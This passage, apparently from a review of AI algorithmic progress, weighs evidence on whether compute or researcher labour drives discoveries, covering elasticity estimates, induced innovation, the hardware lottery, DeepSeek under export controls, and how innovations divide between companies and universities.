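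The two models lead to different conclusions because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a frontier-size experiment. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, a unit of compute costs half as much, but a frontier-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the period studied, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Under the first model, they bought more compute because it had become cheaper, as firms do when they can replace one input with another. Under the second, they spent more on experiments even though these had become more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without an input.

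Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. For the last row below, they used only the part of relative prices that local wage levels predict, in case the companies' own research had raised the wages they paid.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
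| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. This is too generous for the first model, because calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, which is close to Cobb-Douglas and, if anything, on the side of complements.

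### The assumed ratio

The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The assumed 1-to-3 ratio of experiment compute to final training compute may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models are similar. If the true ratio stayed constant, this error would not affect the slope, because it would only multiply K by a constant. But if the ratio rose or fell between 2014 and 2024, both estimates of σ could be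 wrong.

The assumption is especially damaging to the second model. If K is always a third of T, every laboratory would have enough compute for the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the model's key input never varies. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, and once the regression holds it fixed, only headcount can change the left-hand side. An elasticity near zero then means that headcount hardly changed with relative prices, which is little evidence about experiments. Errors in the training compute figures would also tend to lower the estimate, making the inputs look more like complements.

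This weakens an argument for preferring the second model. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation changed σ a great deal, which should not happen if the first model is correct. But because training compute is on both sides of the equation, measurement error alone could produce some of that change.

The other data are patchy too. Headcounts include product and operations staff. The best wage figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its early years, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used. The model treats all workers as equally good, so it can't represent a laboratory that hires better researchers instead of more of them. Cunningham and colleagues now call the findings inconclusive. The study establishes that the answer depends on whether useful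 experiments have to grow with the frontier. Small-scale tests of particular innovations left the same question unsettled.

### Other estimates of compute's contribution

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), looked at individual research papers instead of companies. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson collected 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, some for classifying images and others for finding objects in them. For each model, they recorded the compute it used and how far it improved on the models other researchers were then using for comparison. To measure the quality of the research team, they trained a neural network on author records from about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict how often a paper would be cited and where it would appear.

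In image classification, 1% more compute went with 0.11 to 0.14% faster progress, and in object detection with about 0.25% faster progress. A 1% increase in team quality went with 0.25 to 0.35% faster progress. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated from these figures that a company dividing its research budget efficiently would spend 29 to 44% of it on compute. Equipment usually takes 3 to 20% of research spending in American science and engineering. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution clustered tightly around 1, the Cobb-Douglas case.

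These estimates use measured compute for each model, but they mix discovery with scaling. A larger training run improves accuracy even if nobody has found a better method, and the study counts any improvement over the comparison models as progress. Compute's contribution to discovery alone could therefore be smaller than estimated. The formula for estimating σ is also an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, so it is better at detecting small departures from Cobb-Douglas than at measuring large ones.

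For language models, the most specific figures are guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, based partly on informal poll questions. Greenblatt guessed that a laboratory's researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, after adapting to the reduction. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and labour an exponent of 0.6.

Greenblatt also estimated that compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year and labour by about 1.6. The labour figure is based on a doubling of the quality-adjusted workforce, reduced because two people working in parallel achieve less than one person working twice as fast. These estimates imply that the combined input to research grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6). On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about two-thirds of that growth despite its smaller exponent, because it grew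 much faster than labour.

Ho and Whitfill estimate a higher exponent, about two-thirds, from compute's share of research spending. They assume that companies divide their budgets efficiently. On these estimates, the exponent for compute could be from about 0.3 to 0.7.

This evidence doesn't determine the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and research effort. Greenblatt's 2.5-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute fits equally well with a Cobb-Douglas function that puts a weight of 0.4 on compute and with a function that has equal weights and a σ of about 1.6. The two functions give very different forecasts for a ten-thousandfold increase in effort.

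### Getting more from the same chips

People who argue that compute will hold back an explosion often use an elasticity estimated for other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If that applied to AI research, unlimited effort could speed up progress only about sixfold, as in the fourth row of the first table.

Forethought's Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Most estimates from manufacturing measure effects within about a year, when a factory with twice the workers still has the same machines and layout. Over longer periods firms reorganize, and the elasticity seems to be closer to 1. The estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Finally, they measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having workers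 who are cleverer or think faster.

Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas in smaller models and extrapolating from the results, and stopping unpromising runs early. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 full experiments and can recognize nine out of ten ideas as failures a tenth of the way through a run. Testing ten ideas then takes as much compute as 1.9 full runs instead of 10, so the laboratory can test over 500 ideas. In practice, it would sometimes stop the wrong run, because the ranking of two methods can change near the end of training.

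Savings like these may be large, but a sceptic can reply that once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible, compute limits them again, and that new ideas meanwhile become harder to find. Davidson answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this benefit cancels out, because the same improvement makes the frontier model more capable, so near-frontier experiments have to use more capable models too.

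There is a little direct evidence on how much it helps to choose experiments well. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI research agent that decides which research plans to pursue as its budget runs down. On eight tasks, with everything except the selection rule held fixed, the agent's average score was 0.598, compared with 0.546 when it chose plans at random and 0.563 when it always took the one that looked best. The gain over random choice is modest, at about 10%, but it required no improvement in the plans themselves.

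Greenblatt objects to the complements model on historical grounds. In the 13 years after AlexNet, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and companies should have lost interest in buying more chips. Whitfill replies that compute also became far cheaper relative to wages, so the ratio of compute to labour should have changed unless the two were perfect complements.

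Davidson found Greenblatt's objection persuasive against a model that uses raw compute as an input, but less so against one that uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which has probably not grown much. Davidson also raised a separate limit, that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Extra researchers don't shorten that wait unless they can make each experiment faster.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value would make little difference early in an explosion. The formula only partly supports the second claim. With a thousand times the effort, F is 32 if σ is 1 and about 10 if σ is 0.83, already a threefold difference. With 100,000 times the effort, F is 316 if σ is 1 and 20 if σ is 0.83.

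### Experiments on compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill proposed an experiment in which compute budgets are assigned at random, which would separate the effect of compute from that of staff. They also suggested testing how well methods found in small runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from data. Others have since published work on both questions, including Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets.

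The budget experiment, which would randomly vary both labour and compute, is harder to arrange. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they would like AI companies to produce, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggest AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Their survey of managers about doubling staff and compute would be cheaper still.

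Doubling effort may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, it raises F by 46% if σ is 2, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart, and an experiment would need many teams to do so. Ten times the effort multiplies F by 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8, which are much easier to distinguish. The experiment would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt. Researchers who lose most of their chips for a month might simply wait to get them back, which would make compute look more essential than it is.

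AI agents make it practical to vary research effort widely, and a few studies come close to the proposed experiment. In the NanoGPT tests by METR (2026), newer agents succeeded where older ones had failed on the same chips, so more capable researchers can achieve more without extra hardware. METR also thinks that a less wasteful setup would have lowered the cost of the experiments but probably not raised the largest speed-up, which suggests the agents ran short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. But METR did not vary the supply of chips, and a full test in this contest takes less than two minutes, whereas METR notes that checking some changes to frontier pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute.

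*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated runs of AI coding agents with a fixed compute budget. Among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of the budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This could mean that compute improves results, or that an agent whose search is going well keeps going. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget each completed all 40 experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less compute, so they had not given up early.

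A newer test environment, *RSIGym* (2026), lets experimenters set the budget. The agent pays for generating data, training models and evaluating them from one account, and must stop paid work when the money runs out. Experimenters can therefore repeat the same task with different budgets and see how the results change. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary research effort separately, for example by running more agents or better ones at each budget.

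Inside AI companies, AI systems that do research work compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently valued the extra AI labour more than other uses of those chips. Outsiders can't tell whether the company gave up many experiments for it without knowing how small the share was at the start.

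## How growing compute budgets steer research

A laboratory's compute budget can affect how many methods its researchers can test and which methods they look for. Economists call the second effect induced innovation. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise and the price of machines does not, for example, firms have more reason to invent labour-saving machines.

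Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, points out that "economizing" on an input can mean two things. A technology augments an input if it makes each unit do the work of several. It is biased towards an input if it makes an extra unit of that input more valuable relative to the others. A compute-equivalent gain of 2 augments compute, because each FLOP does the work of two. Whether the gain is also biased towards compute depends on how easily compute can replace the human work that goes into a model, such as labelling data or writing rules by hand. With the same kind of formula as in the previous section,

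value of extra compute / value of extra human work = k · (G/M)^((σ−1)/σ) · (C/H)^(−1/σ)

where C is compute, H is human work, G and M are their productivities and k is a constant. Here σ describes how the inputs combine in building a model, whereas the earlier σ described how they combine in research. If σ is 2, doubling G raises the relative value of extra compute by 41%. If σ is 0.5, doubling G halves it, because the shortage is then of human work.

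*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which technologies people develop. The price effect favours innovations that save scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. The market-size effect favours innovations that work with abundant inputs, because they can be applied to more units. In AI, the price effect means that as compute becomes cheap relative to people, researchers gain more from methods that use compute to save human work. The market-size effect means that a larger stock of chips raises the reward for methods that get more out of them, especially methods suited to the most common kind of chip.

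Researchers augment the more abundant input if σ is above 1, because the market-size effect dominates, and the scarcer input if σ is below 1. Acemoglu shows that in both cases, under weak conditions, technology becomes biased towards whichever input has become more abundant. This result also covers technologies that do more than multiply an input by a constant, so it gives a theoretical reason to expect growing compute to favour methods whose gain rises with scale.

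The incentive to save compute can therefore grow even as the price of a FLOP falls. Training compute has grown much faster than computation per dollar, so spending on a training run must have grown roughly threefold a year, and the reward for halving the run's compute has grown with it.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this idea within AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while most researchers work as if the supply were constant. Building in expert knowledge helps over the length of a typical project, but it gets in the way slightly later, when much more computation is available.

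Chess is Sutton's first example. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

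These examples fit induced innovation less well than they seem to. Hicks expected inventors to respond to prices, but Sutton complains that researchers mostly didn't and instead kept investing in human knowledge until someone else's method won. Cheap compute determined which methods won, but it hadn't led most researchers to look for them, and this kind of steering can take decades.

Research may adapt to growing compute faster now, because laboratories can plan ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size and that developers and investors use them in major decisions. A researcher who knows roughly how much compute the next model will get can look for methods that suit that amount.

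The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, which found that the field had followed Sutton's principles closely. But a trend in published papers could reflect either selection or deliberate search. Sutton's argument also doesn't mean researchers are unnecessary, since modern vision systems still use convolution, which people designed with images in mind.

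### The hardware lottery

The kind of compute matters as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had combined backpropagation, the standard way of training them, with convolutional networks by 1989. But training a network with many layers was impractical because general-purpose processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications it required. That changed in the 2000s, when researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognized cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

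The use of graphics chips for neural networks is fairly strong evidence that hardware steers research, because the chips came from outside the field. People bought them to play games, and they happened to suit neural networks. Most later growth in compute is harder to interpret, because AI's success helped pay for it.

Specialized chips may now favour established methods even more. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers preferred to design for methods that already had many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, a rival to Transformers that lacks efficient hardware. However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023)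 points out that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which creates a market for those chips.

Compute-equivalent gains do not measure how well a method suits a chip, but that fit can still affect them indirectly. The Transformer suits parallel training, which may be one reason researchers put so much more work into it than into the LSTM, and that work may account for some of its measured lead.

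Hooker has since questioned whether it still makes sense to spend bigger compute budgets on bigger models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) explains scaling's popularity partly by how organizations work. It argues that proposing a larger model is less risky than proposing a new optimization technique and fits quarterly planning. If so, large budgets may steer some researchers away from looking for better methods.

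The same essay lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This shows that parameter count is a poor measure of ability, but it is weaker evidence that compute is a poor measure, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. Aya 23 is also the newer model, and one would expect newer models to benefit from algorithmic progress.

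In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker expects more from synthetic data and from compute used when a model answers questions. In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), Hooker predicted that leading laboratories would not make their pretrained models another four times larger with the current architecture, though the models would remain large. Outsiders can't easily check this, because laboratories rarely disclose model sizes. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that pretraining still yields gains, though larger models may not be the reason. Even if Hooker is right, growing budgets would still steer research, but towards reinforcement learning and other uses of compute.

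### Methods that become easier to find

Forethought groups possible methods into pools, each tied to a level of compute. A pool opens when the largest training runs reach the scale at which its methods start to matter, and researchers explore it more thoroughly as more of them can afford that much compute.

A method that gives a threefold gain at every scale still gives that gain if researchers find it two years late. If the gain grows with scale, it will be larger by then and easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a threefold gain today that might be 100-fold in the future.

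That much growth would take a long time. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and Transformers, and compute growing 4.1 times a year, the gain function implies that a threefold gain would double to about sixfold in two years and reach a hundredfold in about ten. A laboratory would not benefit from waiting, because if it adopted the method at once, it would have the same gain by then and better models in the meantime. As compute grows, a laboratory without the method misses a larger gain, so its incentive to look for the method also grows.

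Reinforcement learning on reasoning fits well with the idea that growing compute makes new methods workable, since it would have achieved little with a model like GPT-2. The Transformer fits less well, because there was already enough compute for it years before anybody found it. Forethought's argument explains why such a method is unlikely to go undiscovered for long once compute has grown enough, but not why researchers discover it when they do.

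### Scarce chips and DeepSeek

If abundant compute encourages methods that use more of it, a shortage might encourage methods that need less. The usual example is the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips because of American export controls. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the controls. Josephson compares the model's final training run, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million on H100s. DeepSeek's model was at least as good with about a tenth of the compute.

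In an essay published soon after DeepSeek's next model, R1, Epoch AI describes this as an ordinary example of algorithmic progress. But Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came out only about five months apart, and threefold progress a year would account for a factor of 1.6 over that time. Much of the rest probably comes from Meta's choice of a dense design for Llama 3.1 instead of a mixture-of-experts design like DeepSeek-V3's. Laboratories with plenty of chips also knew how to build mixture-of-experts models.

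DeepSeek had a reason to save compute because it had fewer chips than its American rivals, though it still had far more than most researchers. It used low-precision arithmetic and latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens. But Barnett traced only 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek itself, and even that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The experiments behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design also used about 3,000 times as much compute as those in the original Transformer paper.

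Economic theory gives another reason to doubt that a chip shortage spurred DeepSeek's innovations. In *When does labor scarcity encourage innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) shows that a labor shortage encourages technology that makes an extra worker less valuable and discourages technology that makes an extra worker more valuable. The same reasoning can apply to chips. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's main innovations to keep improving performance at scales nobody has tried, and Josephson thinks the most important ones work best at scale. Such methods make an extra chip more valuable, so a shortage should have weakened the incentive to develop them.

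Acemoglu's model describes a whole economy, and a single company with a fixed supply of chips may behave differently. Still, export controls explain DeepSeek's engineering around the H800's slow connections more convincingly than they explain its general methods. DeepSeek also has no record from before the controls for comparison, because it was founded in 2023 and the first controls took effect in October 2022.

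Josephson expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of major compute-dependent methods. Barnett doubts that American controls will slow algorithmic progress much, because rival countries already have enough chips for most current innovations. Barnett suggests that under strict limits, researchers might turn to methods that suit smaller models. Both could be right, since a shortage can slow research and also change its direction.

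There is little evidence from 2026. The cloud company VEXXHOST reports that Chinese technology companies ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for the year, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. If that is accurate, learning to train with fewer chips had not reduced their demand for more. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, who took the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, are also Chinese. Scarcity may therefore have more effect on which methods laboratories adopt than on which they invent, but American laboratories disclose too little about their training to allow a comparison.

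### Efficiency gains that raise spending

Better methods can also increase the demand for compute. After R1 came out, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that they would spend more, for two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the resulting model is more capable. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use them in place of other things, including human labour. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei similarly saying that companies put all their efficiency gains into training smarter models.

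Greater efficiency does not always raise spending. Epoch AI notes that using water more efficiently has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money. Total spending on AI rises as its price falls only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is above 1.

Spending on AI could eventually fall as a share of the economy, as spending on computers did. Computation became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, then fell as a share once most people had the machines they wanted. But Epoch AI thinks that AI systems able to replace workers would have a much larger market, since wages make up about 60% of GDP.

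Epoch AI also argues that the historical record refutes the idea that efficiency reduces spending, because spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. The record does not refute it, however, since spending might have risen even faster if algorithms had stayed the same. The argument about incentives is more persuasive, and it gives another reason why compute and algorithmic progress could rise together without compute steering research.

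### Telling steering from coincidence

Showing that compute steers research requires a change in the price or supply of compute that then changed what researchers tried. Recent chip prices offer a possible test. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has discussed an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. If Hicks was right, researchers should respond to higher prices by putting more work into saving compute.

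Two problems make this test hard to interpret. First, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the price rise to demand for Claude and for open models, along with fundraising by AI companies, so AI progress helped cause the price rise whose effect the test is meant to measure. Second, when chips become more expensive, so does research done by AI systems that run on them. The price of compute relative to research effort therefore changes less than it would if people did all the research.

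Export controls would make a better test, because governments imposed them for reasons other than steering research. Researchers could count the projects that aimed to save compute, memory or labelled data in affected laboratories and in similar ones elsewhere, before and after the controls. If both groups changed direction in the same way at the same time, shared ideas would be a better explanation than scarcity. The count would have to include abandoned projects. Otherwise, laboratories that tried ideas at random and kept those that worked well in large runs would look as though they had set out to find such methods.

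To test the hardware lottery, researchers need a different experiment, in which they run the losing ideas on hardware that suits those ideas. Hooker noted in 2020 that there was no cheap and easy way to compare an algorithm's performance on several kinds of hardware at once.

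## Whether innovations come from large labs or universities

If researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods, the laboratories with the most compute should produce most of the important ones. Universities should keep a large share if progress depends mainly on ideas and labour. The origin of past innovations is therefore indirect evidence about what drives algorithmic progress, because companies and universities differ in more than compute.

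Companies also hire many of the best researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites a finding that large companies hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Some of these people might have made the same discoveries if they had stayed in academia. A better test would follow individual researchers as they move, to see whether they discover more once they have more compute.

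Citation habits also favour companies, because lists of innovations usually start from the papers that model developers cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) studied about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022 and found that industry-funded papers were more insular in their citations than other papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry papers favour their own sector more strongly than academic papers do. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because methods that companies never publish can't appear on any list.

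### The origins of widely used methods

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, identified 26 innovations used in at least one of the ten largest language models with public documentation, and looked for the earliest paper to introduce each one. Google originated 14, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. If each innovation is counted once for every one of the ten models that adopted it, the totals are 55, 19 and 13, which are nearly the same proportions.

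These figures compare companies only with one another. Cottier and colleagues left out innovations whose authors all worked at universities, such as Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on. They included an innovation if even one author had a company affiliation. For example, they credit layer normalization to Google, although all three of its authors were at the University of Toronto and only Geoffrey Hinton also worked at Google.

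Google originated one of the listed innovations for every 720 of its roughly 10,100 papers in the study's publication data, and OpenAI originated one for every 33 of its 163. The number of researchers alone can't explain that difference. OpenAI's researchers had a lot of compute each, but the company was also selective about whom it hired and what it published. Cottier and colleagues urge caution about the list of innovations, which involved some arbitrary choices, such as dropping weight decay because they could not settle where it came from.

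Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 includes work from universities. The table below shows the number of innovations by sector and category, as Barnett classified them.

| Type of innovation | Company | University | The university innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 7 | 1 | RMS normalization |
| Data and tokenization | 2 | 2 | Byte-pair encoding; ending training on high-quality data |
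| Cheaper computation | 5 | 2 | FlashAttention; warp specialization |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | |
| Training across many chips | 8 | 1 | Context parallelism |
| Optimizers and other training methods | 5 | 1 | AdamW |
| Total | 29 | 7 | |

Barnett has no category for joint work, so papers by mixed teams appear under one sector or the other. He counts LLM.int8(), a method for running models with 8-bit numbers, as a company innovation, although its first author was at the University of Washington. He counts the work on high-quality data as a university innovation, although some of its authors were at Apple. Universities working alone therefore produced at most six of the 36 innovations.

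Developers' preference for their own work explains part of the imbalance. Meta and DeepSeek each used innovations of their own in their models, nine in total. Without these, the universities' share rises from 19% to 26%. The share changed more over time, from four of the ten innovations from before 2020 to only three of the 26 since then. This decline could have happened because useful experiments became too expensive for universities, or because their best researchers left for companies.

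Some university innovations spread widely. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh introduced byte-pair encoding to machine translation in 2015 as a way to handle rare words. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words become single tokens and rare ones break into familiar pieces. Only five innovations appear in Barnett's lists for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and two of them, byte-pair encoding and AdamW, came from universities. FlashAttention, which a team mostly at Stanford published in 2022, became a standard way to speed up attention.

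However, counting innovations equally overstates the universities' contribution. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which account for most of the past gains in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, came from Google and from DeepMind, which Google owns. AdamW and RMS normalization brought much smaller gains, so companies produced nearly all of the progress if each innovation is weighted by its gain.

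Even so, the Transformer is poor evidence that discovery needs a company's compute, since many universities could have afforded the eight chips behind it. Google's advantage was more likely its people, or the freedom and engineering support it gave them. The Chinchilla rule is better evidence, because finding it took many large training runs. Some innovations come from outside large labs, such as the Muon optimizer, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. Some university teams also have a lot of compute, such as the one behind context parallelism, which used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

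### The compute divide

Ahmed and Wahed coined the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing power between large technology companies and most universities. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the 2012 ImageNet contest as a turning point. AlexNet's victory that year showed that neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat other methods, which few researchers had expected. To estimate what would have happened without this turning point, they built an artificial comparison for each AI conference from conferences in other areas of computer science, which deep learning had hardly affected.

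Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicted, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The companies' papers also used more deep learning vocabulary than the universities' papers did. Ahmed and Wahed take this as evidence that access to compute drove the divergence.

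Their method shows fairly convincingly that something changed after 2012, but compute wasn't the only change. Deep learning also made AI much more valuable commercially, which gave companies a reason to hire researchers and publish more. Elite universities gained almost as much as companies did, partly through joint work with them. This could mean that top universities used companies' compute, or that talented researchers did well wherever they worked.

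Universities have since almost stopped developing leading models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, joint teams produced 5 and universities produced 1. But universities still accounted for 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11% for companies. The number of industry publications among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

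The 6 in that last comparison must exclude joint work, since Google alone contributed to 7 of the 100 in 2024. Companies may also have cut back on publishing their best work. At most, the figures suggest that universities can still do influential research without training the largest models. A notable model requires a large training run almost by definition, so the 87 to 1 ratio is evidence of who can afford such runs and only weak evidence of who finds new methods.

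In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much hardware researchers use. They collected 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior author was at a university for 4,851 of the papers and at a company for 1,425. Among accepted papers that reported how many graphics chips they used, the median was four. Citations correlated modestly with the number of chips and more strongly with total computing speed.

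The median of four chips is weaker evidence for ideas over compute than it seems, because only 13% of the papers were about pretraining, and those used significantly more chips than the rest. Most of the papers were about adapting or running a model that someone else had trained. A university team can do that cheaply because a company such as Meta has paid for the pretraining and released the model. Only about 17% of the papers reported the number of chips, and those figures tend to be too low. When Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors, 46% of those with comparable figures had used more chips than their paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

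### How much "secret sauce" companies have

A company that discovers better methods should get more from the same training compute than its rivals do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted the equation

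ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where y is the score after correcting for guessing and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or secret sauce, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The period term for the latest models is 0.69, for example, so shared progress since the earliest ones was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute.

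Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the model term explained 47%, which leaves about 21% for shared progress and differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period with the best model of the last. They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest model to reach that score.

| Contribution to the change in the left-hand side | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Reaching 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
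|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounted for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, with shared progress and company advantages contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

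The share attributed to compute at the frontier depends heavily on compute figures that look too high. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using an outside estimate, while Epoch AI estimates only 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a later model. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the models that relied on such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best remaining model, and they still found that compute dominated. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the usual formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are used for every token. As a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion per token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower.

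This correction changes the result. From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the left-hand side of the equation rose by about 1.8. Scaling contributed 1.5 of that using the study's compute figure, but only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter, using the corrected figure and the same coefficient. This estimate is rough because refitting the equation would also change the coefficient. Still, the claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier is much less secure than it looks.

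The estimate of shared progress is also odd because almost all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, and none came between the second and third. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the effect of extra compute grew over time, as it would if newer methods helped more in larger runs. The effect was about 25% larger in the last period than in the first, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero.

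### Do companies with more compute have better methods?

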